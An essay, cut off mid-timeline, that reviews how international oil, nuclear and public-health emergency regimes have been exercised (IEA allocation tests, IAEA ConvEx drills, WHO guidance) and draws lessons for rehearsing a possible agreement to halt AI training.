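# International emergency exercises in oil, nuclear safety and public health, and how to rehearse an AI training halt

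## What dormant emergency arrangements are and how they are exercised

A dormant emergency regime is an international arrangement whose emergency procedures can go unused for years and then have to work within hours or days. Three such regimes have long records of both rehearsal and real use. Oil-importing countries have agreed to hold emergency stocks and act together when supply fails. Two nuclear conventions provide for warnings and help after an accident. The International Health Regulations (IHR) govern how states report and respond to health threats that cross borders. An agreement to halt the training of the most capable AI models, if states ever concluded one, would also have to work at short notice after long periods without use.

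An emergency arrangement that nobody is using can develop faults that daily use would have revealed. Officials who knew the procedure move to other posts, phone numbers go out of date, and the law under which a minister could order companies to release oil expires, while the arrangement looks unchanged on paper. In the OECD's *Compendium of International Organisations' Practices*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which runs the oil arrangement, says the main strength of its regular exercise is that it keeps the response system operable despite staff turnover in national administrations and in the agency itself. The *Joint Radiation Emergency Management Plan of the International Organizations* (2006), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its partner bodies reissue every two years, lists updated contact details among the main changes since the 2004 edition and tells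 users to remove old copies from their operational systems.

An exercise is a planned rehearsal of an emergency response to an invented event. Exercises are the usual way to find such faults before a real emergency, and the faults they can find depend first on what people are supposed to do under the regime.

### The three regimes

The oil arrangement is based on the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* of 1974, which created the IEA after the 1973 oil crisis (Likumi.lv, Latvia's official law portal, carries the text as amended in 2022). Each member must hold reserves equal to 90 days of its net oil imports, keep a programme for cutting demand ready at all times, and pass any laws needed to carry out the agreement. If the group loses, or can expect to lose, oil supplies equal to 7% of its consumption, every member cuts demand by 7% and they share the remaining oil. When the IEA's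 Secretariat finds that supply has fallen that far, a committee of senior officials and then the Governing Board, on which all members sit, have at most eight days to review the finding. Members then have 15 days to implement the measures, unless a special majority of the Board votes to stop, limit or delay them. Under the 2022 voting table, that majority requires at least 23 of the 30 countries listed.

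The IEA has since moved away from sharing physical oil and towards releasing emergency stocks onto the market through collective actions, which the members must agree on first. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, the Secretariat assesses the disruption and may recommend a release, the consultation should take a couple of days, and each country contributes in proportion to its share of the members' oil consumption. Members have taken six collective actions since 1974, the latest and largest announced on 11 March 2026. The Secretariat cannot release oil itself, because the stocks belong to governments, national stockholding agencies and companies, and compulsory stocks can be released only when a government authorises it.

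The two nuclear conventions date from September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state to notify "forthwith" the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that may be physically affected if an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety there. The IAEA must pass the warning on. The Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the convention lists 136 parties. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lets a state request experts and equipment. States that are asked must promptly decide whether they can help, but they may refuse, and the requesting state directs the aid on its own territory. The IAEA transmits requests and offers its own resources, but it coordinates other countries' help only if the requesting state wants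 it to. It cannot order a government to report an accident or accept a team.

The International Health Regulations, which states revised in 2005, bind 196 countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) sets out the current text in *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). States must maintain the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks, and must notify WHO of any event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern" within 24 hours of assessing it. The Director-General of WHO decides whether an event is such an emergency after consulting the state concerned and a committee of experts, and does not need a vote of the member states. Once the Director-General has declared an emergency, he or she can only issue recommendations, which the regulations define as "non-binding advice".

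The health regulations also show that an emergency arrangement can continue when its members no longer share the same rules, so officials from two countries may be working from different texts during an emergency call. States may reject amendments, and some did. According to the WHO's *International Health Regulations* overview, the text in force since September 2025 applies to 182 of the 196 parties. The United States is not among them because it formally rejected the 2024 amendments, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries.

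In all three regimes, the secretariat can gather facts, sound an alarm and advise, but acting on an emergency depends on national ministries, national laws and, for oil, private companies. Most of what could fail is therefore within countries, where the secretariat sees little of it between emergencies. The drafters did foresee that a state might be hard to reach. Both nuclear conventions require each state to name a contact point, the office that sends and receives emergency messages, and to keep it available continuously. The health regulations require the same of each country's focal point, and also require states to confirm the contact details every year. The only way to find out whether someone will answer at night is to call.

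### Types of exercise

The simplest exercise is a communications check, in which organisers send a message to every contact point and time the replies. The IAEA's overview, *EPR exercises and training* (EPR stands for emergency preparedness and response), places this at the lowest of the agency's three levels of exercise. The check reveals dead numbers, unstaffed desks and slow replies, but not whether the person who answers knows what to do next or has the authority to do it. The part of the IEA's exercise that takes place in members' capitals goes one step further. It runs entirely by email, and officials have to supply emergency oil data as well as reply.

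The 2023 version of WHO's emergency manual defines a drill as any supervised activity that tests or trains a single operation. A communications check fits this definition. The manual separates such practical exercises from discussion. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through what they would decide in a scenario, without carrying any of it out. The organisers give them invented news or data, called injects, as the discussion proceeds. Tabletops are good at exposing design faults, such as two plans that contradict each other, a decision that three agencies each believe belongs to someone else, or a step that nobody has legal authority to take. They don't test whether officials can do what they describe, such as notifying a ministry within the hour. A fact sheet from WHO's European office describes the setting as "informal, stress-free", which helps people learn but makes the exercise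 a poor guide to how they would perform under strain.

The main part of the IEA's exercise is close to this type. Delegates travel to Paris for two days. An independent oil market expert, typically retired from the industry, leads the discussion, and professionally made videos, acted by agency staff, present the disruption. Members are not obliged to attend, but as a general rule they all do. The event can teach a newly appointed official how a collective action works. It is unlikely to reveal whether that official's ministry could run one on a public holiday, because participants have known the date for some time and have no other work that day.

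Functional exercises move people back towards their ordinary posts and test several parts of a plan together. Staff use real procedures to respond to an invented event. These exercises reveal faults in communication and coordination between organisations, such as a warning that goes no further than the health ministry because the ministry's contact list is out of date. A full-scale exercise adds the movement of people and equipment in real time, often over several days and with many agencies. Organisers learn only at this level that the monitoring vehicles are in another province, or that the second night shift has no trained staff.

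In its guidance on pandemic plans, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2020) distinguishes discussion-based exercises, which develop plans and make people familiar with them, from operations-based exercises, which test whether the plans work and identify gaps in resources. The division is sound, but it leaves out warning time. Organisers can run a check, a drill or a full-scale exercise without telling participants the date, which makes it a no-notice exercise. If people expect a communications test, the result reflects how well they prepared for it, so a no-notice test is a better way to find out who is on duty.

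### The exercise cycle

An exercise starts with its objectives, because they determine what anyone can conclude from it afterwards. "Improve coordination" is too vague for an evaluator to measure. A more useful model is the standard in the WHO's *Handbook for Developing a Public Health Emergency Operations Centre* (2018) that even the basic type of national emergency centre should be able to activate within 120 minutes, which an evaluator can time. The handbook lists three aims for an exercise, which are validating plans, giving staff practice and testing procedures. These aims can conflict, because a trainer helps participants who get stuck, while a tester needs to let them fail and record where.

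Planners then write a scenario that tests the objectives, and a timed list of injects. Injects are new developments that participants must respond to, such as a shipping route closing or a laboratory withdrawing the previous day's result. For the oil exercise, a team in the IEA Secretariat designs the scenarios with guidance from senior national delegates and industry advisers, and the preparation takes about six months. During the exercise, evaluators record what participants do and how long they take.

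After each oil exercise, participants fill in a survey, the Secretariat reviews the event, and delegates discuss the conclusions in confidential meetings. Confidentiality may well make people more candid, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell which faults came up or whether anyone fixed them. The survey is better evidence of whether participants found the exercise useful than of faults in parts of the system they did not use.

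WHO takes a more open approach in *After Action Reviews and Simulation Exercises* (2018). For an exercise to count towards WHO's monitoring of the health regulations, the country must submit a minimum report within four weeks. That report goes online, but publishing the full version is optional. WHO uses the term "after action review" only for real events, and advises holding one within three months, while the people involved still remember what happened. In wider use, an after-action report is a written account of what worked and what failed in an exercise or a real response.

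Correcting the faults that an exercise reveals is the last and most expensive step. Under WHO's guidance, governments rank the recommendations and put those that need money or political commitment into their national health security plans, where someone can fund them and follow them up. Ideally, the next exercise then tests the corrections. That requires countries to keep holding exercises, and in newer guidance, which the public health network EMPHNET announces under the title *National Health Simulation Exercise Programme*, WHO urges them to replace sporadic events with a standing programme. According to the 2023 version of its emergency manual, WHO had supported 150 exercises in member states since 2016, but that figure does not measure how many faults governments fixed as a result.

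### How often to test, and how much

Reliability engineers face the same problem with standby equipment, such as a backup generator, which can break without anyone noticing while it sits idle. Say the generator fails λ times a year on average, and engineers test it every T years and immediately repair any fault they find. A failure is about equally likely at any point between tests, so it stays hidden for T/2 years on average. Multiplying this by the failure rate shows that the generator is out of order for about λT/2 of the time.

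These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured a failure rate for an emergency regime. Let λ be 0.2 a year, or one disabling fault every five years on average. Testing every two years leaves the arrangement broken for 0.2 × 2 / 2 = 20% of the time. (The exact figure is about 18%. The formula slightly overstates downtime when tests are far apart, because something already broken cannot break again.) Testing quarterly reduces this to 2.5%.

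The gain from frequent testing depends on prompt repair. If each repair takes a year, an arrangement tested quarterly is out of order about 18% of the time, no better than one tested every two years and repaired immediately. Real faults are also less regular than a constant rate implies. For example, a change of government can replace a whole chain of officials in one month.

A larger problem is that the formula assumes tests find every fault. Suppose half the failures occur in parts that no test covers. In an emergency regime, these might be the legal power to give an order or a company's ability to obey it. Each half then fails at a rate of 0.1 a year. Nothing ever reveals a fault in the untested half, so faults accumulate there, and the chance that it has failed after t years is 1 − e^(−0.1t), or about 63% after ten years.

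How much a test covers can therefore matter more than how often it is held. If a test covers half of the arrangement and is held every two years, the chance that something in the whole arrangement is broken around the tenth year is about 67%. Testing the same half every quarter lowers that chance only to about 64%, while testing the whole arrangement every two years would lower it to about 18%.

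## Rehearsals of emergency oil sharing, 1976 to 1992

Between 1976 and 1992, the IEA rehearsed its oil-sharing system seven times, in exercises called Allocation Systems Tests (ASTs). Each took weeks to run and, by the 1980s, about a year and a half to prepare. Members spent much of that preparation arguing about which parts of the system to test. The arguments over the 1983 and 1985 tests are unusually well documented because the General Accounting Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, attended the planning meetings and observed both tests.

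### How the sharing system was meant to work

The 1974 agreement has a second trigger above the 7% one. If members lose 12% or more of their normal oil consumption, each must cut its own consumption by 10% instead of 7% (GAO 1993).

The Secretariat then calculates each country's supply right, the amount of oil it is entitled to, from its past consumption, the required cut in demand and its emergency reserves. A country with less oil than its supply right has an allocation right, meaning that other members owe it oil, while a country with more has an allocation obligation. In the invented crisis of the 1983 test, for example, the United States lost 1.1 million of the roughly 16 million barrels it consumed each day. Its supply right was 2.4 million barrels a day below normal consumption, so it owed its partners the 1.3 million difference.

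GAO's *Assessment Of U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency's Fourth Test* (1983) describes three types of allocation, which can happen at the same time. In type 1, companies rearrange their own shipments as they see fit. In type 2, they offer to give or receive particular cargoes, and the IEA matches the offers with help from oil-industry supply experts. In type 3, if a country still owes oil, the IEA can tell its government to order a company to ship some. The designers expected the two voluntary types to account for nearly all the reallocation.

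When the IEA was founded, the international oil companies said they would volunteer oil only if they trusted that their competitors would bear part of the loss. The agency therefore urged each member country to set up a fair-sharing programme, which spreads the burden across all its oil companies. The United States had domestic controls that could do this until 1981, when it abolished them without replacing them.

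### The first three tests

The first test ran in Paris from 4 October to 18 November 1976. According to GAO's *U.S. Oil Companies' Involvement In The International Energy Program* (1977), it had three two-week rounds, each representing a month of a real emergency. At the start of each round, the organisers telexed details of a new disruption to 31 oil companies, which replied with adjusted figures for their production, imports and exports. The Secretariat calculated which countries owed oil and which were owed it, and the companies then offered cargoes until the accounts balanced as closely as possible.

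The organisers kept this test simple. Between seven and nine industry experts matched the offers, although a real emergency would have needed about 20, and all of them had helped to design the test. The oil data was nearly a year and a half old. Governments did not submit their own figures, and the national organisations that would manage an emergency in each country took no part. The test could therefore check the calculations and the matching, but not whether any government was able to do its share. It also showed that fair sharing could be a serious problem.

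It also showed how much work US competition law would create, since rival companies were deciding together who should supply which market. US officials monitored 236 formal meetings, some as short as a minute, and the industry experts logged another 1,191 conversations that no official attended. The experts were still complaining about this burden in 1985.

The IEA considered the second test, in 1978, an overall success, although the test did not cover the price of the oil that companies would exchange. The third, in autumn 1980, ran for two full monthly rounds and took up a good deal of the companies' time and money. Later tests had one full round and a shortened second one, largely to reduce the burden on the companies.

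### The 1983 test

Preparations for the fourth test, AST-4, began in December 1981 and took 17 months. The test ran for eight weeks in May and June 1983 and involved all 21 members. Companies made offers only in the first five weeks. The US Department of Energy assigned more than 80 people to the test, full-time or part-time. As in earlier tests, the organisers assumed that governments had already agreed to activate the system. No company diverted real oil, and no government imposed real limits on consumption.

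The scenario was set in 1981. It began with sabotage of oil-loading facilities in Nigeria and a partial blockage of the Strait of Hormuz, which actually closed in 2026. Persian Gulf supplies fell by half and Nigerian supplies by three quarters. IEA members lost 4.9 million barrels a day, or 16% of their supply, more than they had lost in any real crisis up to then. Twelve countries owed oil to the other nine, with the United States owing the most and Japan entitled to the most.

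The Department of Energy decided to rely on higher prices to cut American consumption, without rationing, price controls or use of the government's oil stockpile, the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Using a model, the department estimated that the price would have to rise from $38 to $98 a barrel, and it assumed that this would happen within two months. It also forecast that national output would be 5% to 6% lower for the rest of the year and that about 2 million more people would be out of work.

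GAO doubted that the market would adjust so smoothly. The department had assumed that companies and consumers would not hoard oil, although hoarding had helped to drive up prices in earlier disruptions. The plan also depended on other members doing less than the IEA formula required. Together they had to cut consumption by 2.7 million barrels a day, but the department assumed that their rationing and reserves would cover only 1.7 million. Had these measures covered the full amount, the world price would not have reached $98, and American consumption would not have fallen far enough. Less than a week before the test began, the State Department sent over an analysis that also questioned whether the market would adjust rapidly.

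The reserve held about 135 million barrels, and the government could have released 1.6 million barrels a day for 45 days. Instead, the Department of Energy announced that it would keep filling the reserve. State and congressional participants objected, and two weeks into the test the department responded by assuming that most companies supplying foreign oil to the reserve would break their contracts, citing events beyond their control. More than two thirds of this oil came from the United Kingdom, an IEA member whose production the scenario had not disrupted. The British government refused to accept the assumption or to change its export figures. The assumption also cut the American obligation by 54%, from 6.8 million to 3.1 million tonnes, and some IEA officials suspected that the department had made it for this reason.

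This manoeuvre arose from a real legal problem, which was better discovered in an exercise than in an emergency. The department's lawyers had advised that cancelling deliveries already under contract might require a presidential decision to draw down the reserve.

American companies offered 8.1 million tonnes, well over twice the obligation, and the department concluded that it did not need a fair-sharing programme. The details of the offers cast doubt on that conclusion. Nearly two thirds of the oil came from companies that did not normally take part in IEA work and had been invited less than two weeks before the start. One of them offered more than the entire US obligation, and more than it had imported into the country in all of 1981. Of the 14 major companies that made offers, ten had said they would need fair sharing or had assumed that it was in place, and those ten accounted for 88%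 of the major companies' net offers.

Departments had also failed to settle their differences beforehand. The Department of Energy's emergency office disagreed with the State Department, and with the international office in its own building, about what the 1974 agreement required. Nobody used the interagency group set up to resolve such disputes. The official who ran the American emergency organisation day to day acknowledged that he had not read the test guide until after the test began. When the participating states asked for federal aid to cope with the effects of $98 oil, they got no response, partly because senior economic officials outside the Department of Energy could not take an active part.

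These embarrassments led to changes. The United States agreed to be one of the first countries to have the IEA review its emergency system. In February 1984 it announced that in a severe disruption it would generally draw on the reserve early and in large amounts. GAO's *Status Of U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* (1985) reports that other members became more confident that the United States would meet its commitments.

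### The dispute over price

After the 1980 test, all members agreed to consider including price. They wanted to learn how much negotiations would delay shipments and how many offers would fail because buyer and seller could not agree. The United States used a price in its domestic part of the 1983 test, but the companies exchanging oil internationally did not have to agree on one.

GAO's *Determination Of Oil Price In The International Emergency Sharing System* (1982) describes how the attempt to include price in the test failed. A technical group considered methods ranging from a free market to full regulation, and proposed a market-based one with some limits. The committee designing the test could not agree on it. The Secretariat then suggested collecting limited price information separately from the main test, with no negotiations, but the committee rejected that too. In October 1982 members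 settled for a test without price and asked a group of independent experts to comment on it.

Most governments and companies had wanted price included in the testing. The United States, West Germany and several oil companies opposed this. American officials argued that an artificial price might become a false standard in a real emergency, and that companies would not bargain realistically with no money at stake. Supporters asked why companies' behaviour should be less believable on price than on the other matters the United States was willing to test.

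Members also disagreed about what the price should be in a real emergency. The 1974 agreement based it on comparable commercial transactions, which the United States took to mean the market price. But the IEA's emergency manual called for long-term contract prices, which in a shortage would probably be lower than prices for immediate purchase. Some importing countries preferred the manual's version because it would cost them less.

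The exercises left out price, so they did not test the point at which voluntary sharing was most likely to fail. The IEA can match a cargo with a buyer, but the two companies still have to agree on terms. If enough companies fail to agree, governments have to start issuing orders. The company that made the enormous offer in 1983 told GAO it did so only because it assumed it would get a better price abroad than at home. Members agreed on a flexible pricing standard in December 1983, but GAO found that they still had no quick and binding way to settle price disputes.

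### The 1985 test

The House Committee on Government Operations reviewed the American performance and in May 1984 called for a more demanding test next time. Among other things, it wanted the Department of Energy to involve more states and outside groups, examine the domestic effects of a shortage, and either test a fair-sharing system or be ready to issue compulsory supply orders.

The US administration instead proposed that the only purpose of the fifth test, AST-5, should be to train people in the essential international procedures, and members largely agreed. According to GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1987), the administration wanted to perform well after the criticism of AST-4 and show that it was a credible partner. It was also trying to persuade other members to rely more on oil stocks and less on sharing, and feared that another controversy would make this harder. One aim listed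 in an internal briefing was to "minimize AST-4 controversy" that could threaten these policies.

Some American proposals went too far for everyone else. One was that each country should simply assume it had cut consumption by the required amount. All the other governments and most companies objected that such rules were too artificial, and the final design was a compromise. The guides for the two tests differed as follows:

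| Part of the test | AST-4 (1983) | AST-5 (1985) |
|---|---|---|
| National emergency procedures | Countries expected to include them | Optional |
| Cuts in consumption | Countries explained how they achieved them | No explanation required |
| Fair sharing | Countries told companies and the IEA their approach | Removed from the guide |
| Companies outside the IEA's reporting group | Large ones expected to take part | Governments could invent their offers |
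| Oil data | Corrected before the test | Errors left in |
| Failed deals | None | IEA cancelled some matched offers |

The last two changes made the test harder. The IEA cancelled 24 matched offers, and the industry experts found new matches for about 11 million barrels in two and a half days. But members rejected proposals for a common oil price, mock price negotiations, compulsory supply orders and a second full round. The Department of Energy followed the House committee's advice to settle disputes and brief officials beforehand, and it tried to get more realistic data. It did not carry out the other recommendations.

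The test ran from 20 September to 16 November 1985. To ensure that the test had enough offers of oil, the United States told its companies not to add to their stocks and to list any surplus oil as having no present destination, which made it available for the IEA to allocate. In earlier tests, the industry experts had to badger companies for oil. This time they had too much and sent back a substantial part of what the Americans had "volunteered". Some of the October oil had reached the United States, or nearly reached it, before the experts could begin redirecting it. In a real emergency, the US government would have had no legal power to stop companies building up stocks.

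The surplus also changed the accounts, because the Secretariat treated oil without a destination as belonging to a 22nd country and not as American supply. As a result, the United States, which had owed the most oil in 1983, was now entitled to about 500,000 barrels a day, even though it was sending oil abroad.

Nearly everyone called the test a success. The members' emergency committee said the test had again shown that the system could handle a large disruption effectively and fairly. Only Italy was generally dissatisfied, because the test had left out price. American states, which had been active in 1983, could now only watch, and Kansas told the organisers, "you kept your word; our input was zero." Seven countries complained that the import and export figures reported by trading partners still did not match. The Secretariat found the gaps large enough to turn some countries' rights into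 obligations, or the reverse, depending on whose figures it used.

### Whether a test can simulate a market

The United States wanted a narrower test. In September 1984 it told the Secretariat that no exercise could adequately reproduce market conditions in a real disruption, including the psychology of buyers and sellers, so trying to measure the effect of government policy in a test would produce misleading conclusions.

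This is partly right. The players in these tests risked no money, and the senior executives who would decide how much oil to give up did not take part. The $98 price in AST-4 came from a model, and companies saw it before they decided what to offer, so their offers are weak evidence of what they would do in a crisis. No test of this kind could show whether a price rise would cut consumption by 2.4 million barrels a day within two months.

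Many of the faults exposed in 1983, however, had little to do with market psychology. Officials had not read the guide, departments had not agreed on a policy, and stopping deliveries to the reserve raised an unresolved legal question. GAO similarly argued that a test can exercise the mechanics of a policy even if it cannot measure the policy's full effect. Economic models can also roughly estimate the damage, as they did in 1983, when the forecast led the states to press for aid.

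The United States had an especially strong reason to test compulsory supply orders. They were its fallback if companies did not volunteer enough oil, but the government had no system ready for issuing them. An official said that some ways of choosing which companies would receive orders would take up to two months to set up. Under the existing regulations, a company could avoid an order by failing to agree on a price. Officials could have practised drafting and delivering an order without simulating a market, and Sweden did simulate a market during AST-5.

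The American argument also undermines the favourable verdict on the 1985 test. If companies' behaviour in a test is a poor guide to what they would do in an emergency, then their generous offers in a test are poor evidence that the system would work, especially when a government required them.

### The release of January 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an embargo then stopped both countries' oil exports. The IEA determined that the loss was below the level needed to trigger sharing. But members had agreed in July 1984 to coordinate early use of their stocks, or comparable measures, in a disruption of any size that threatened severe economic damage. The IEA's official history says the response to the Gulf crisis was essentially of this type.

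On 11 January 1991, members adopted a plan to make 2.5 million barrels of oil a day available. Government and company stocks would supply 2 million, and the rest would come from restraining demand and switching to other fuels. There was no shortage at the time, and the plan was meant to cover losses that the approaching war might cause. It was the first time members had responded to a disruption together, and they believed it had succeeded. GAO asked whether an earlier release, soon after the invasion, would have reduced the economic harm from the price rises that followed.

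The ASTs had prepared members for part of this. Officials in national capitals had practised sending oil data to Paris and working with companies, and 14 countries had simulated drawing on stocks in the first round of AST-5. This practice probably helped in 1991. The United States had also rehearsed outside the programme. Shortly after AST-5, it offered about 1.1 million barrels from its reserve in a test auction and awarded contracts for 1 million. That sale may have been better preparation for 1991 than the eight weeks of simulated sharing before it.

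Members had not rehearsed the joint decision to act. In July 1984 the Secretariat had drafted a proposal to begin AST-5 before the trigger, so that members could practise assessing a disruption and agreeing on a joint release. The Department of Energy thought it a good beginning. The State Department opposed it, partly because other countries might decline to release stocks in the test and set a bad precedent for a real crisis. The United States opposed the proposal, and the Secretariat never put it to the full membership. In 1987 GAO noted that no test had ever covered assessing a disruption or agreeing on a joint release, both of which members had to do in January 1991.

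The IEA ran no more ASTs after 1992. GAO's list of its work on the tests includes no review of the sixth or seventh, so much less is known about those two. The series most likely ended because members no longer expected to use the sharing system. No disruption had ever activated it, and in the Gulf crisis members had relied mainly on stocks, as the United States had been urging since the mid-1980s. Some companies had also asked for longer gaps between tests because of the expense. The IEA's current exercises, which rehearse stock releases, did not begin until 2002.

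## Nuclear accident exercises before 2011 and the test at Fukushima

The two nuclear conventions exist because the Soviet Union was late to warn other countries about the Chernobyl accident. Reactor 4 exploded at 01:23 on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told nobody abroad. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet news agency acknowledged an accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

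The conventions made it a legal duty to notify "forthwith", but they set no deadline in hours and created no regular meeting at which the parties could agree on one. The IAEA's *Meeting of the Representatives of Competent Authorities* (2003) records that the agency first brought together the competent authorities, the national bodies that carry out the conventions, in June 2001. The notification convention had been in force for more than 14 years by then.

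### The three levels of ConvEx

The IAEA calls its tests of these arrangements Convention Exercises, or ConvEx. Its *Third Meeting of the Representatives of Competent Authorities* (2005) sets out the scheme that took effect in January 2006. Of the two kinds of contact point it describes, a national warning point must answer at any hour, while a competent authority has the expertise to judge a message and act on it but may be unstaffed overnight.

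ConvEx-1 checks whether the contact points can be reached. Once a year, the IAEA faxes a test message to all of them. Warning points have 30 minutes to acknowledge it, and competent authorities have until the next working day to log in to a protected website and confirm that they can use it. States know the month of the test but not the day or hour. They may also send a test message to the IAEA up to once a quarter.

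ConvEx-2 tests what people do with a message, and the 2006 scheme had four versions of it. In the first, whose date was also not announced in advance, the warning point had to alert the competent authority, which had two hours to read the message online and confirm that it had done so. In the second, authorities received a series of messages about an invented accident and had an hour to complete the official forms after each one. The third lasted up to eight hours, with one country playing the "accident state" and keeping the others informed. In the fourth, participants practised requesting and offering help over three days. States knew the dates of the last three versions in advance.

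ConvEx-3 tests the whole system, usually by building on a national exercise the host country is already holding. Information must pass from the plant operator to the national regulator, then to the IAEA in Vienna and on to other governments, while press officers practise informing the public. The IAEA planned to hold one every three to five years and to announce the details beforehand.

Under this scheme, countries were tested without notice only on the first alert and the first reading of it. A country that had to explain a developing accident to the rest of the world always knew the date in advance. In the "accident state" version of ConvEx-2, the Secretariat also gave that country its input messages beforehand, so the exercise could show whether the country passed information on correctly, but not whether it would have had any to pass on in a real accident.

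### Gravelines, 2001

The first full-scale exercise took place on 22 and 23 May 2001 and simulated an accident at Gravelines, a nuclear plant on the French coast near Belgium. It lasted about 24 hours and involved 55 countries and five international organisations. Its organisers called it JINEX 1, and the IAEA later counted it as the first ConvEx-3.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *INEX 2000 Exercise Evaluation Report* (2005) describes a simulated accident that was deliberately slow. It began with a small leak, other equipment failed over the next few hours, and the reactor core started to break up after 11 hours. Only 3% of the core melted before the cooling systems came back. Participants had heard about the scenario at a meeting in Dunkirk four months before the exercise.

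The fictional release contained 180 billion becquerels of radioactive caesium (a becquerel is one atomic decay per second). In its 2015 report, the IAEA estimated that the Fukushima accident released 7 to 20 quadrillion becquerels of caesium-137 into the air, roughly 40,000 to 110,000 times as much. The organisers used the actual weather on the day, and the wind blew steadily from the north-east, so neighbouring countries had no urgent decisions to make about protecting people. The French authorities simulated the evacuation of 8,000 residents, but no other government had to choose between following French advice and issuing its own. Only the Nordic countries reported testing how to coordinate measures such as restrictions on travel and trade.

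One aim of the exercise was to test whether the web could replace fax. Several countries built websites for it, but the IAEA mostly used its own site to post messages France had faxed. The Nuclear Energy Agency concluded that states were not yet ready to make full use of the web and should keep fax as a backup.

Public information was the weakest part of the exercise. The agencies issued a joint press release beforehand but did not test how they would coordinate their statements during the exercise, and the evaluators found little coordination of statements to the media. One test happened by accident when, according to Nuclear Engineering International, German media misread a statement from the German environment ministry and reported the invented accident as real. The ministry had to issue a second statement explaining that it was an exercise.

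A month after the exercise, the Nuclear Energy Agency (2001) called it a "successful world-wide exercise" in its bulletin. But the agency's evaluation, dated April 2005, reported that only 24 of the 55 countries had answered its questionnaire and that many lessons from the agency's four exercises of 1996 to 1999 "remain to be acted upon". Although the IAEA had published a separate evaluation in 2002, the Nuclear Energy Agency's came out only about five weeks before the next full-scale exercise, too late to shape it.

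### Late replies and missing time limits

In June 2003, the competent authorities discussed the problems that drills had exposed. Contact points were receiving the same fax more than once. Some officials were confused by Coordinated Universal Time, the common clock for emergency messages, which could leave them unsure whether a radiation reading came before or after an explosion. Some contact points had low success rates, and the authorities asked the IAEA to test those more often.

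Roles also overlapped. Members of the European Union had to report an accident separately to the European Commission and the IAEA. The meeting supported linking the two systems so that one message would serve for both. It also asked the IAEA to examine how its emergency messages fitted with the system for rating and publicising nuclear events, because the two could produce different accounts of the same accident.

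The authorities also wanted guideline times for notification, and asked for a draft by June 2004. Most of them expected to hear about an emergency at a nuclear installation within two hours. In July 2005 they did not accept the proposed times and asked the Secretariat for something "more realistic", in line with what states could do. Countries therefore still had no agreed deadline for reporting an accident to Vienna.

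By then, the IAEA had found that most contact points performed equally well in communications checks, while "a limited set" repeatedly had serious problems. It concluded that running the same tests at the same frequency would not improve results much, so it cut the number of basic tests to make room for others. More authorities took part when an exercise fell within their working hours, so the IAEA also proposed running some exercises region by region. This would raise attendance but make the exercises less like an emergency that happens at night.

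### Cernavodă, 2005, and Laguna Verde, 2008

The second full-scale exercise, on 11 and 12 May 2005, simulated an accident at Cernavodă in eastern Romania. Romania notified the IAEA, which informed the other participants and coordinated the response to mock requests for assistance. The IAEA (2005) reported that 61 member states and seven international organisations had "successfully completed" the exercise.

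The competent authorities discussed the results two months later and recommended publishing the exercise report and acting promptly on its main lessons. They also asked for "more varied and imaginative" scenarios, and for exercises covering malicious acts and emergencies outside nuclear plants. They thought the proposed five-year gap before the next full-scale exercise was too long, so they moved the exercise from 2010 to 2008. The work of preparing and evaluating such exercises was one obstacle to holding them more often.

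The third exercise took place on 9 and 10 July 2008, with 75 states and ten international organisations. In the scenario, described in *43-hour Global Drill* (Martincic and Obrentz, 2008), a fire broke out at five in the morning in a pump room at the Laguna Verde nuclear plant, on Mexico's east coast. Conditions at the plant then worsened and Mexico reported casualties. Almost two dozen IAEA staff at a time worked in shifts for 43 hours. The simulated accident affected a few states directly and might have affected some others, while many more had to deal with a public that believed it was in danger.

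The Swiss emergency centre, NAZ, has described how the exercise began for its staff. At about six in the evening, Swiss time, a message on the IAEA's protected website reported a minor fire that was already under control. An hour later, the Mexican regulator reported that the fire had damaged the cooling system, and NAZ began calling in a core team. One of its concerns was Swiss citizens in Mexico, and many governments would later have the same concern about their own citizens in Japan.

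The simulated accident reached level 5 on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs up to 7. According to Scoop's *Nuclear accident drill in Mexico hailed a 'success' by UN agency* (2008), Rafael Martincic of the IAEA, who led the evaluation, called the exercise a success because it had revealed weak points as well as strengths. The IAEA had promised a report on the main findings. Evaluators presented the lessons to the competent authorities in July 2009, but the published record, the IAEA's *Fifth Meeting of the Representatives of Competent Authorities* (2009), does not list them. The exercise report was on the agency's login-protected pages.

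The IAEA's publications from the time are more general. The *Nuclear Safety Review for the Year 2008* (2009) called for clear communication procedures to keep the public informed, and for more drills at all levels, covering both safety and security. At the 2009 meeting, the authorities agreed that the system for sharing lessons was weak and that nobody had settled how to finance international assistance. They supported a wider range of scenarios, including malicious acts, but warned the Secretariat against holding full-scale exercises more often. An IAEA official at the meeting also described a project on protecting nuclear plants against tsunamis.

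### March 2011

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. The tsunami that followed flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Japan was eight hours ahead of Vienna. The IAEA entries in this timeline follow the agency's public updates, and their times are approximate.

| Japan | Vienna | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 14:46 | 06:46 | Earthquake. The three reactors in operation shut down |
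| 15:42 | 07:42 | TEPCO tells the national regulator that the plant has lost its AC power |
| 16:15 | 08:15 | The IAEA's emergency centre learns of the earthquake from the agency's own seismic safety centre, and then contacts Tokyo |
| 16:45 | 08:45 | TEPCO reports that it cannot confirm that water is reaching reactors 1 and 2 |
| 19:03 | 11:03 | Prime Minister Naoto Kan declares a nuclear emergency |
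| 20:45 | 12:45 | The IAEA relays Japan's report of a heightened alert at the plant, with no release detected |
| 21:23 | 13:23 | Japan orders people within 3 km to leave |
| 12 March, 05:44 | 11 March, 21:44 | Japan extends the evacuation to 10 km |
| 15:36 | 07:36 | A hydrogen explosion wrecks the building around reactor 1 |
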